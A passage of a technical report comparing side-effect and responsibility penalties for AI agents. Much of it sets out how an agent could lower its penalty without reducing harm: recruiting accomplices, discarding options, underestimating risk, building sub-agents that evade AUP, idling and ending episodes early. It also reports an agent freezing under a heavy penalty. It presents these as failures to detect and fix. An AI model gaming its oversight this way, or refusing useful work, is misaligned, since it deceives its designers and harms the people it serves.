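| The agent breaks a vase that another agent was certain to break five steps later | At most 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
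| The agent puts a vase on a belt, and it breaks five steps later | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The agent does harm that nobody listed | Depends on the options lost | Depends on the auxiliary rewards | 0 | 0 | 0, unless the utility function covers it |

All five measures penalize an agent that breaks a vase that would otherwise have survived. They disagree about the other cases.

**Another agent breaks the vase.** The vase also breaks in the inaction baseline, so neither side-effect measure penalizes the agent, and counterfactual harm is 0. The degree of responsibility and blameworthiness depend on whether the agent could have stepped in, because an omission can be a cause and a failure to take a better option can be blameworthy. Penalizing either one can therefore lead the agent to interfere in ways the inaction baseline was meant to prevent. If an owner decides to smash her own vase, a robot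 that could stop her is penalized for letting her. The designer can avoid this by naming a narrower outcome, such as "the vase breaks against its owner's wishes".

**The agent saves a vase.** Krakovna and colleagues point out that taking a vase off the belt is reversible, so relative reachability does not penalize it if the measure ignores how long the reversal would take. AUP penalizes taking the vase off because it counts gains as well as losses, so an AUP agent will save the vase only if the reward for doing so exceeds the penalty. The degree of responsibility and blameworthiness are both 1 for standing by, so penalizing either gives the agent a reason to save the vase even without a reward.

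In offsetting, the agent puts the rescued vase back to be smashed. Krakovna now attributes this to the reward, which the agent gets only once, for lifting the vase. If the agent got a reward at every step while the vase was intact, it would have no reason to put the vase back. Counterfactual harm has a version of the same problem. Putting the vase back counts as 1 unit of harm if the default action is to do nothing at the latest step, but as no harm if the default is to have done nothing from the start, because the vase would have broken anyway.

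**The vase would have broken anyway.** The agent could not have stopped the other agent. In the baseline, the vase lasts another five steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 for the rollout, those steps carry 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.05 of the weight, so the relative reachability penalty is at most 0.05. AUP compares the two worlds at a single later step, when the vase is broken in both. Only the degree of responsibility gives the agent the full score of 1, because its test can hold fixed the fact that the other agent did not act. If the agent could have saved the vase, its blameworthiness would also be 1.

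A car on a winding road needs a baseline other than doing nothing, because doing nothing would cause a crash. Teng and colleagues compare a car's action with a safer alternative. With a baseline like that, the car would be penalized for spilling its passengers' coffee.

**The effect is delayed.** The relative reachability penalty is 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95 for a vase that breaks after five steps and 0.37 for one that breaks after a hundred, provided the agent could have taken the vase off the belt until the last moment. AUP compares the two worlds at a single step, so it gives the full penalty if the vase breaks before that step and no penalty if the vase breaks afterwards. The degree of responsibility is 1 however long the delay.

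The measures also differ in whether they give the agent a reason to undo what it has started. In another of Krakovna's examples, a car accelerates towards a crossing where a pedestrian is in the road. As with the open front door, a stepwise penalty with rollouts penalizes the car when it accelerates, then gives it no reason to brake and may even penalize braking. When the named outcome is "the pedestrian dies", the car's degree of responsibility is 0 if it brakes and 1 if it drives on.

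Suppose a robot leaks oil and kills a plant, and the designer never thought to list harm to plants. A penalty based on degree of responsibility or blameworthiness can't apply, because it has no specified outcome to score. A side-effect penalty can, but only if the plant's death changes what the robot itself could do later. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes this point about AUP and the future-task method, which protect the agent's own options rather than the person who might be harmed. For example, AUP's penalty would hardly change if a vase broke on the other side of the world.

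Krakovna also doubts that a useful measure can ignore human values. She mentions Stuart Armstrong's example of an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. The spill is harmless if the water is ordinary but could matter if the water is special, and the agent can't tell which without knowing what people care about. Designers could add this information by weighting some states more heavily. Krakovna still sees an advantage in keeping the penalty separate from the task reward, because that makes it easier to inspect.

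### Turner's attempt to isolate an agent's own effects

In 2018, before developing AUP, Alex Turner tried to base a side-effect penalty on responsibility. He wanted to penalize a machine for its own effects but not for what a person nearby chose to do. A machine penalized for both might become "clingy", meaning that it would stop other people from having effects too. He assumed that the machine could predict everything, including how people would react, and he developed the penalty in stages.

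If the machine and the person each act once, the inaction baseline is enough. The penalty covers whatever would not have happened if the machine had done nothing.

If the person and the machine act repeatedly, the person can react to the machine. Suppose the machine says something and the person responds by breaking a vase. The vase would have survived if the machine had kept quiet, so the inaction baseline penalizes the machine for the person's decision. Turner therefore had the person in the baseline act as if the machine had carried out its plan. The vase then breaks in the baseline too, and the machine receives no penalty.

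In Halpern-Pearl terms, Turner froze the person's actions at their actual values. The Halpern-Pearl definition gives a different result here because it also counts an act as a cause if the outcome depends on it with nothing frozen. The machine's remark is therefore a cause of the breakage, with a degree of responsibility of 1.

Freezing the person's actions doesn't work if the machine changes what the person can do. In Turner's example, the machine pushes a vase to the left and the person then decides to break it, which is possible only because of the push. In the baseline, where there is no push, the person's frozen action misses the vase and the vase survives, so the machine is again penalized for the person's decision.

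At each step, Turner's next version has the machine compare a simulation in which it acts and then stops with one in which it stops just before acting. To avoid penalizing the machine for the person's decision, both simulations must have the person respond only to what the machine did before that step. When the machine simulates the push, the person has not yet reacted to it and leaves the vase alone. At the next step, the push has happened in both simulations, so the person breaks the vase in both.

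This version can still penalize the machine for damage that never happens. If the machine pushes a vase off a table and then catches it, the simulation that stops after the push ends with a broken vase. Turner's final version counts an effect only if it also occurs, at the same time step, when the machine carries out its whole plan. The number of simulations grows with the number of steps but not with the number of people.

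A machine cannot easily use a coming disaster to excuse damage it causes, because the effects have to match exactly. If an asteroid is about to hit the Earth, the machine avoids a penalty only for damage that the asteroid would have done to the same objects, in the same way and at the same moment. In the table's fourth case, Turner's measure would penalize the agent because the vase breaks five steps early.

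The final version removed the machine's reason to be clingy, but a machine that isn't penalized for people's decisions can threaten or manipulate them into doing the damage. If it is instead penalized for everything people do in response to it, it has a reason to restrict what they can do. Turner thought there might be no way to avoid this trade-off without difficult value judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable. He could not find a value-free way to distinguish a person who breaks a vase at gunpoint from one who breaks it by choice.

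Krakovna questioned part of the trade-off, arguing that immobilising people would itself be a very large effect, so a machine penalised for people's reactions might learn to avoid influencing them unduly.

Turner guessed that a better version might use something like the Shapley value. Suppose a vase breaks only because a machine persuades a person to hit it. The machine and the person each have a degree of responsibility of 1, so the machine doesn't reduce its penalty by getting the person to break the vase. The Shapley value gives each of them 1/2, so the machine halves its penalty. Neither score distinguishes honest influence from manipulation. If an owner smashes her vase because a machine told her it was a fake, the machine gets the same score whether it lied or told the truth. A normality ranking could treat lies and threats as abnormal, but someone would have to write it.

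### Whether responsibility matters

Turner later decided that thinking about effects on the world had been the mistake. AUP measures only the agent's own options, so it doesn't require deciding who caused which effects.

The researcher Koen Holtman was not convinced that designers could avoid the question of who is responsible. In his example, Alice and Bob have a son, Carl, who breaks a vase. Who is responsible depends on many things, including Carl's age, and society uses a complex set of rules to decide. A similar question arises when one machine builds another. Holtman expected that a measure would need to include specific facts about its environment to be reliable in complex settings. Turner replied that simple measures already worked in complex environments and that responsibility was "a red herring in impact measurement".

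In a further exchange, Turner and Holtman turned out to have partly different aims. Turner mainly wanted to keep an agent from gaining power, and thought that if the agent was more capable than people, preventing ordinary damage would be hopeless without doing so. He agreed that preventing all ordinary damage would require information about what things are, because a count of lost options does not show how people value pigeons and cats. Holtman thought that power-seeking becomes catastrophic mainly when two or more power-seekers with conflicting goals interact, so even Turner's main aim would require a model with several players.

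Turner's view is convincing for an agent about to disable its own off switch, since it is obvious who is doing it, but less so for a warehouse full of machines. AUP compares each action with doing nothing, which is already a simple test of responsibility and has the weaknesses of the but-for test. In the table's fourth case, for example, AUP does not penalize an agent that breaks a vase just before another agent would have broken it.

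### Side effects and the law

Ashton (2022) argues in *Defining and Identifying the Legal Culpability of Side Effects Using Causal Graphs* that calling a harm a side effect tacitly lowers responsibility for it, because people understand side effects to be unintended. In medicine, for example, a side effect is a reaction other than the intended one.

Ashton proposes identifying side effects by listing the outcomes a policy is intended to achieve, then adding every intermediate outcome they require. Anything else the policy causes is a side effect. A cook who intends to make an omelette therefore also intends to break the eggs, whereas a robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room has caused a side effect. This rule prevents anyone from claiming to have intended only the final result. It is especially relevant to machine learning, where the designer sets the goal and training finds the means.

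The procedure depends on how broadly one states the purpose. If an AI system's purpose is only to produce a cancer drug, patients living longer counts as a side effect. Krakovna and her interviewer discuss the same difficulty, and she has no good answer to how a designer could separate all of a task's wanted consequences from the unwanted ones.

An unintended harm can still be culpable. Ashton uses the four levels of the Model Penal Code, an American model for criminal law:

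- **Purpose:** the person aims to bring about the harm.
- **Knowledge:** the person knows that the harm is almost certain.
- **Recklessness:** the person foresees the harm and goes ahead anyway.
- **Negligence:** a reasonable person would have foreseen the harm.

Suppose a robot takes a short route although its model predicts a 99% chance that it will break a vase. If we treat the model's predictions as the robot's beliefs, the robot acts with knowledge, the level of culpability just below purpose. If the model predicts a 20% chance, the robot is reckless. If the model contains nothing about vases breaking, the robot is at most negligent. When a careful route has no risk and no other drawback, the robot's blameworthiness by its own beliefs is 0.99, 0.2 and 0 in the three cases.

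These levels seem more useful for investigating an accident than for setting penalties, since a smaller penalty for negligence would favour agents with poor models. Ashton suggests that identifying true side effects can help explain why a policy is going wrong. The designer may need to change the agent's goal if the damage was a means to it, but a penalty may be enough if the damage was a by-product.

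### Choosing and combining the penalties

A responsibility penalty suits serious harms that the designer can name, such as injuries to warehouse staff, especially when several agents are involved and the records are good enough to build a causal model. A side-effect penalty is better when the designer can't predict what might go wrong, the agent is the main source of change, and doing nothing is safe. Krakovna warns that "doing nothing" is usually easy to define in a toy environment but not in the real world.

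A designer can also subtract both penalties from the reward, as long as the weights account for the overlap. If the agent should lose 30 points for breaking a vase and the side-effect penalty already subtracts 10, the responsibility penalty should subtract 20. But the two penalties can conflict. When a vase is about to fall off a belt, AUP with the same weight subtracts 10 points for saving it, while blameworthiness subtracts 20 for letting it fall, so the agent saves it. If the weights were reversed, the agent would let it fall unless it was also rewarded for saving it.

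The designer could also use the side-effect measure to find harms missing from their list. A program could flag the episodes with the largest deviations from the baseline, and people could decide which involved real harm. The designer could then add those harms to the causal model as named outcomes.

*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) combines the approaches differently, by dividing the penalty for a joint side effect according to blame. In one example, warehouse robots carry large shelves through a narrow corridor. One robot alone does no harm, but several together block the way for people. A central program calculates the joint penalty and divides it among the robots, and each robot then plans separately using its own share. Only the program needs a model of the side effect, which comes from either the designer or human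 feedback.

To assign blame, the program changes only the features that matter for the side effect and that the robot controls, such as the size of its load. It then finds the lowest joint penalty that the robot could have achieved. If *R* is the actual joint penalty, *R*\* the largest possible one and *R*ᵢ the lowest that robot *i* could have achieved, each robot's share is proportional to

½(*R*\* + *R* − *R*ᵢ)

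apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Rustagi and Saisubramanian chose this method over the Shapley value because they consider the Shapley value too expensive to compute for hundreds of robots. They report that their method reduces side effects effectively in simulations and with mobile robots.

The formula also penalizes robots that could not have reduced the penalty. Suppose *R* and *R*\* are both 10. Robot A could have reduced the penalty to 2 by carrying a smaller load, robot B could have reduced it to 6, and robot C could not have reduced it. The formula gives them values of 9, 7 and 5, so their shares of the penalty are 4.3, 3.3 and 2.4 points. Robot C receives almost a quarter of the total, which might teach it to avoid the corridor for no reason.

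Leaving out *R*\* would fix this example, since A's penalty would then be 6.7 points, B's 3.3 and C's zero. But if the corridor stays blocked unless two robots change their loads together, no robot can reduce the penalty alone, and the corrected formula would divide by zero. The original formula gives the robots equal shares in that case. A designer could therefore leave out *R*\* whenever at least one robot could have reduced the penalty alone, and use equal shares otherwise.

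The robots also put their tasks first. They reduce side effects only while the task reward they lose stays within a set allowance. With an allowance of zero, a robot would keep the corridor clear only if it could do so without losing any task reward. This priority may be acceptable when the side effect is a blocked corridor, but for an injury the designer would need to reverse it or set a large allowance.

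## Ways an agent can lower its score without doing less harm

An agent can reduce a responsibility penalty by doing less harm or by changing something else the penalty depends on, such as how many others took part, what the agent could have done instead, or what it believed. Training favours whichever is easier. Most of these other changes don't reduce an outcome penalty, because it depends only on whether the harm occurs.

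Two of the failures below, an agent manipulating its own degree of responsibility and an agent acting through a sub-agent, come from published work. The other worked examples are original to this report and are calculated from the definitions of the scores.

### Recruiting accomplices

Suppose eleven agents vote on a harmful plan and it passes 6–5, so each supporter has a degree of responsibility of 1. If one supporter wins over an opponent before the vote, the plan passes 7–4. One other supporter would then have to switch before any single vote mattered, so each supporter's degree of responsibility falls to 1/2. The harm is the same, but it is now fault-tolerant, in the engineering terms that Chockler and Halpern used, because two supporters would have to change their minds to stop it instead of one.

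With a penalty weight of 10, the first accomplice reduces the agent's penalty by 5 points, the second by 1.7 and the third by 0.8. If the agent loses 1 point for each accomplice it persuades, it recruits two.

The trick works less well when the plan's other supporters are unreliable. In the last two columns of the table, the agent is sure to vote for the plan, but each of the others has a 10% chance of switching at the last moment.

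| Accomplices recruited | Agent's score, everyone reliable | Agent's expected score, others unreliable | Chance that the plan passes, others unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.59 | 59% |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.62 | 89% |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0.47 | 97% |

One unreliable accomplice slightly raises the agent's expected score. Two cut it by a fifth and make the plan almost certain to pass.

A designer would see the average score per accident fall while the number of accidents stayed the same or grew, with more agents involved in each one.

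The designer can fix this by treating the invitation as an action too. Suppose the recruit joined only because the agent asked. The plan would have failed if the agent had neither asked nor voted for it. Both changes are the agent's, so its score is again 2/2 = 1 under the *m*/*k* version, which counts an agent's actions together. Averaging over all the causes with equal weights, as Triantafyllou and colleagues allow, also works. The agent's score is 1/6 in the 6–5 vote and rises to 0.24 when it recruits, because not asking was a second way it could have helped stop the plan. But if the model has no variable for the invitation, the averaged score falls to 1/7. The designer therefore has to record who asked whom, and agents may find ways to ask that the record does not cover.

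### Removing one's own alternatives

Blameworthiness depends on how an agent's action compares with what else it could have done, so an agent can lower it by having fewer options. Suppose a robot looks after a storeroom with a 0.9 chance of fire. The robot loses 1 point for keeping a fire extinguisher and 3 more for using it, which cuts the chance of a fire to 0.1. The penalty for blameworthiness has a weight of 10, and the designer does not excuse the robot on account of the lost points.

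| Plan | Chance of fire | Return if only the last step is scored | Return if the whole policy is scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the extinguisher | 0.9 | 0 | −8 |
| Keep it but don't use it | 0.9 | −9 | −9 |
| Keep it and use it | 0.1 | −4 | −4 |

If the designer scores only the last step, the robot gets its best score by throwing the extinguisher away. By the time of the fire, it can no longer make a difference, so its blameworthiness is 0. Scoring the whole policy compares discarding the extinguisher with the best plan the robot had at the start, so the robot keeps the extinguisher and uses it.

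Triantafyllou and colleagues (2022) found a related fault in the degree of responsibility. In their example, an assassin halves the score by being ready to poison the glass a second time. Their corrected score also works in the storeroom case. Suppose a fire breaks out, and the robot would not have used the extinguisher even if it had kept it. Discarding the extinguisher scores 1/2 under Chockler and Halpern's original definition, because a second decision would also have to change for the outcome to be different. It scores 1 under the 2022 version, because the robot makes both decisions.

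A robot can also give up an alternative by choosing not to gather information. Suppose a worker is standing in one of two aisles. With its camera on, the robot can pick the empty aisle, so driving into the worker's aisle has a blameworthiness of 1. With the camera off, each aisle carries a 0.5 risk of hitting the worker, so neither choice is blameworthy.

To catch this, a designer can track, at each step, the lowest risk the agent could still achieve. Discarding the extinguisher raises that risk from 0.1 to 0.9 before anything has burned. The step-by-step version of blameworthiness penalizes the agent for each such increase, so the penalty falls on the act that removed the option. However, a program has to work out the best achievable plan from every state, which is often harder than training the agent. It also misses options that the agent gave up before scoring began.

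### Self-serving beliefs

The degree of blame depends on whose probabilities the program uses. If it uses the agent's own, a robot that puts the chance of toppling a shelf at 0.03 instead of the true 0.3 cuts its blame tenfold. Suppose the penalty is 100 times the blame, and pushing past the shelf saves 10 points. The true figure gives an expected penalty of 30 points, so the robot would go round, but the false figure lowers that to 3, so it pushes. A robot that is certain the shelf will hold has a blame of 0, like the marksman who was wrongly sure of having blanks.

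If the penalty affects the part of the network that estimates risk, training will push those estimates down, whether or not the robot's behaviour becomes safer. The robot can therefore underestimate risk without lying in any ordinary sense. Side-effect penalties that use an agent's own predictions have the same weakness. Naiff and Goel explicitly assume that the agent does not tamper with its own model of the world, and compare such tampering to interfering with its reward. Under Nayebi's belief-based penalty, an agent that damages its off switch but remains 90% confident that the switch works would receive no penalty for the damage.

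Honest ignorance is less of a problem for the degree of blame, because the average charge falls only when the estimates are too low on average. (Blameworthiness is more exposed, as the example of the camera shows.)

An agent can also lower its blame by holding false beliefs about other agents. In a 2021 simulation by Triantafyllou and colleagues, one agent steered across a grid while a second could overrule it, incurring a penalty each time. The second agent planned its interventions by assuming how often the first would act well. Under the Shapley value, an incorrect assumption could give the second agent less blame than the correct one, while under marginal contribution and average participation its blame was lowest when the assumption was correct.

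Comparing the agent's predictions with the actual accident rate can reveal whether it underestimates risk. If it gives each of 100 pushes a 3% chance of toppling a shelf, about 3 shelves should fall, so 30 falls would show that its estimate is too low. Underestimates of rare harms take much longer to detect. If the true risk is 0.3% per push and the agent puts it at 0.03%, there is a 74% chance that 100 pushes will cause no accident.

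Paying the agent for accurate forecasts helps but does not make it fully honest. Suppose the designer subtracts *K* times the squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 for a fall, 0 for none), as well as λ times the forecast itself. If the agent knows that the true risk is *q*, its best forecast is

*q* − λ/(2*K*)

With λ = 100 and *K* = 1,000, the agent reports a risk of 0.3 as 0.25. Nayebi's approach avoids this trade-off by ranking truthfulness above both low impact and the task, but it still requires a way to check whether the agent is truthful.

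A safer option is to take the probabilities from a separate model that the designer trains only for accuracy. *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation* partly does this. Its program learns from experience how long each action delays a harm, using update rules that do not involve the reward. But the agent still chooses which experiences the program learns from. If it never tries tightening a loose bolt, the program may never learn how long the shelf could have stood, and so may assign too little blame. The designer would have to make the agent do some deliberate exploration, and the separate model will still make errors.

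### Acting through a sub-agent

An agent can also leave the harmful part to a machine that it builds. Stuart Armstrong worked out how this defeats attainable utility preservation (AUP) in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020). In his grid world, a robot earns its task reward when any robot reaches a blue button. AUP uses one auxiliary reward, for any robot reaching a red button, and penalises the builder when its ability to earn that reward changes. With the stepwise inaction baseline, the builder proceeds as follows:

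1. It assembles a second robot, still without legs, from parts lying next to it. Its own quickest way to the red button is unchanged, so it pays no penalty.
2. It programs the second robot to stand still for two turns and then do whatever the builder would like done. If the builder headed for the red button now, it would arrive just as soon as before, so the penalty is still zero.
3. It attaches the legs and switches the second robot on. The two-turn pause means that this does not affect the builder's route either.
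4. It does nothing from then on. The baseline is also to do nothing, so the two never differ and the penalty stays at zero, whatever the second robot does.

In an example from Armstrong's *Appendix*, the second robot goes straight to a device that lets it teleport anywhere, which represents becoming very powerful. The penalty was supposed to keep the first robot away from that device.

Changing the baseline restores only part of the protection. Suppose AUP compares the world with one in which the builder did nothing from the start, and penalises gains in ability. The builder starts eight moves from the red button and is penalised for moving any closer, so it has to take a 28-turn route to the blue button. A second robot can pass close to the red button without causing a penalty, which shortens the route to 9 turns, although pressing the red button would still cause one. With a discount factor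 of 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.05 by the long route and 0.39 by the short one. The builder therefore gains by building the second robot if that takes fewer than 19 turns.

This works only if the builder gives up some control. If it could shout "go south" and the second robot would obey, the builder could get the red button pressed in one move, and AUP would count that as a gain in the builder's own ability. Naiff and Goel note that, in general, sub-agents can get round a penalty on gaining abilities but not one on losing them. Relative reachability penalises only losses, so sub-agents are less of a problem for it than for AUP. Turner called the gap between an agent's measured and actual power the main open challenge for such measures.

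*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), however, predicts that penalties that preserve flexibility will favour sub-agents that the builder can easily stop or redirect, at least when resources are limited and the future is uncertain. It also warns that an unstoppable sub-agent can be a winning move in some competitive situations, and that proving safety properties for sub-agents is still largely an open problem.

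Armstrong's construction can fail against scores based on causation, because building a machine is itself an act with consequences. Suppose a robot builds a sub-agent, which breaks a vase that would otherwise have survived. The table treats the robot and the sub-agent as separate agents.

| Score | Builder's score |
|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1 |
| Blameworthiness, if the builder was sure the vase would break | 1 |
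| Blameworthiness by the builder's own beliefs, if it gave the risk as 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 |
| But-for test with the sub-agent's actions held fixed | 0 |

The builder's Shapley value falls further if it splits the job among more sub-agents. With nine sub-agents that must all act before the vase breaks, the builder's share is 1/10. The last row matters to a designer who holds other agents' actions fixed so that a machine is not penalized for people's choices, which is one side of the trade-off Turner faced. That designer needs an exception for anything the machine itself built or started. Counterfactual harm needs the same exception if the designer excludes every causal path through another agent.

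Signs of this failure include an agent that collects task rewards while idle, and new programs, accounts or scheduled jobs that stay active after the agent has finished.

Fixing AUP would require measuring the sub-agent's abilities as well, and Armstrong doubts that anyone can define a sub-agent well enough. A boulder that the robot sets rolling could do the same job as a sub-agent, and it makes no sense to ask what the boulder could have chosen to do. The degree of responsibility does not require distinguishing sub-agents from other objects, since the boulder and the programmed machine both connect the builder's act to the damage. When the designer divides a penalty, the simplest fix is to charge an agent for its own share plus the shares of everything it built. This requires a record of what the agent started, which may have to go back a long way, and it makes useful delegation riskier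 for the agent.

### Doing nothing

If the score treats omissions as harmless, or the default action is to do nothing, an agent can always score 0 by standing still. Suppose a hospital robot earns 10 points for delivering medicine but has a 0.2 chance of knocking somebody over on the way. With a penalty weight of 60, a trip scores 10 − 12 = −2 points on average, so the robot stays where it is and the patient doesn't get the medicine. If the designer adds the missed dose as a second outcome with a weight of 5 and counts omissions, staying still scores −5 and the robot makes the trip.

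Trained agents have shown this kind of behaviour. The AUP agent in SafeLife stopped moving when researchers raised the penalty far enough. In the densest motorway traffic, most test episodes ended without a crash but with some cars still waiting to merge.

More subtly, an agent can lower its score by abandoning a task halfway through. Suppose a robot takes the weight of a shelf while a colleague unbolts it, and then lets go. Under a stepwise default, letting go counts as doing nothing at that step, so it scores 0. If the default is never to have taken the shelf, letting go scores a harm of 1. But that default would not count the harm if a robot took over a shelf that was already falling and dropped it in a worse place, unless the program also modeled where the shelf would have landed. A better default might be to finish the job or hand it over safely, just as a shop clerk's default changes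 once the customer has paid.

A designer cannot detect any of this from low scores, and has to look at idle time, abandoned tasks and harm to people the agent was supposed to help. Triantafyllou and colleagues observed in 2021 that a rule that assigns no blame to anyone satisfies all their basic properties except efficiency, and they warned that too little blame can have bad effects.

Penalising omissions also causes problems. It can make a robot stop an owner from smashing her own vase, and it means blaming all 100 doctors for not treating a patient whom only one was assigned to treat. A list of duties avoids most of these problems, but somebody has to write it and keep it up to date.

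### Exploiting errors in the causal model

An agent can exploit the choice of variables in the causal model. If the model does not record which machine touched a shelf, a second machine's push lowers a robot's score from 1 to 1/2. Suppose pushing saves 20 points and the penalty is 30 times the score. Pushing alone is then worth −10 and pushing alongside another machine is worth 5, so the robot learns to wait for another machine. A growing share of accidents with a second machine nearby would be a sign of this. Recording contact solves the problem when one machine's push clearly lands first, but it requires more sensors and a longer search for contingencies.

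A second way for an agent to lower its score is to end the episode before the harm occurs. If a robot loosens a bolt and the shelf falls 20 steps later, a robot that finishes its delivery in 15 steps ends the episode before the shelf falls, so its actual-cause score is 0. Running the simulator for a while after the agent finishes lets the score include any harm that occurs in that time, but it makes every episode take longer.

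The card-game searches change at most four actions, and an agent can also exploit that limit. An assassin who has five chances to poison a glass, and would use each one if the glass were still clean, scores 0. The repaired score does not help, because the program never finds the case it applies to.

An agent can lower its score by exploiting errors in a learned model without deliberately looking for them. Suppose a robot can choose among 100 routes, each with a true 0.3 chance of bringing down a shelf. A learned model estimates these chances with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of about 0.1. The estimates are right on average, but the robot picks the route with the lowest estimate, which will be about 0.05, a sixth of the true risk. With only 10 routes, the lowest estimate would be about 0.15, so the problem grows with the number of options the agent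 can search.

A designer can detect this by comparing predicted and actual accidents separately for routes the agent chooses and routes picked at random. If the model is accurate on random routes but too optimistic on chosen ones, the agent is exploiting it. One fix is to train five independent models and use the highest of their estimates as the penalty. In the example, the lowest penalty among the 100 routes would then be about 0.27, close to the true value. However, the penalty for an average route would rise to about 0.42, which makes the robot overcautious, and using five models doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. Retraining the model on the routes the agent prefers also works, but it requires a good simulator or real accidents.

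Some errors will not show up in accident rates, because several causal models can fit the same data. For example, an agent trained on harm scores that rely on the Gumbel-Max assumption could move harm from one group of patients to another without penalty, as long as the total did not rise. Only extra measurements, such as allergy tests, would reveal the change.

### A checklist

Before training:

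- **Work through small cases by hand.** Include the 7–4 vote, the fire extinguisher, the sub-agent and the dropped shelf. If the harmful plan has the highest return, change the score.
- **Solve a small version of the task exactly.** Compare the best policy under the score with the best one under an outcome penalty, and find a reason for every difference.
- **Change the model.** Add or remove a variable, extend the recording time and raise the search limit. Any large change in the scores marks a place that an agent could exploit.

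During training:

- **Plot total harm next to the average score.** Count all the harm, whoever caused it, including harm that happens after an episode ends.
- **Count participants and options.** Look for more agents per accident, new programs or machines, and a rise in the lowest risk that the agent could still achieve.
- **Compare forecasts with accidents.** Do this separately for the actions that the agent prefers.
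- **Measure idle time and unfinished tasks.**
- **Rescore a sample of episodes with a second causal model.** Keep that model out of training, so that the agent cannot adapt to its errors.
- **Watch the penalty weight if it adjusts itself.** The guarantee that Overman and Bayati proved no longer holds if an agent has brought its score to 0, because no weight will then change what it does. With a target of 15%, a step size of 0.1 and a violation on half of all steps, the weight would climb by 35 every thousand steps while the violations continued.
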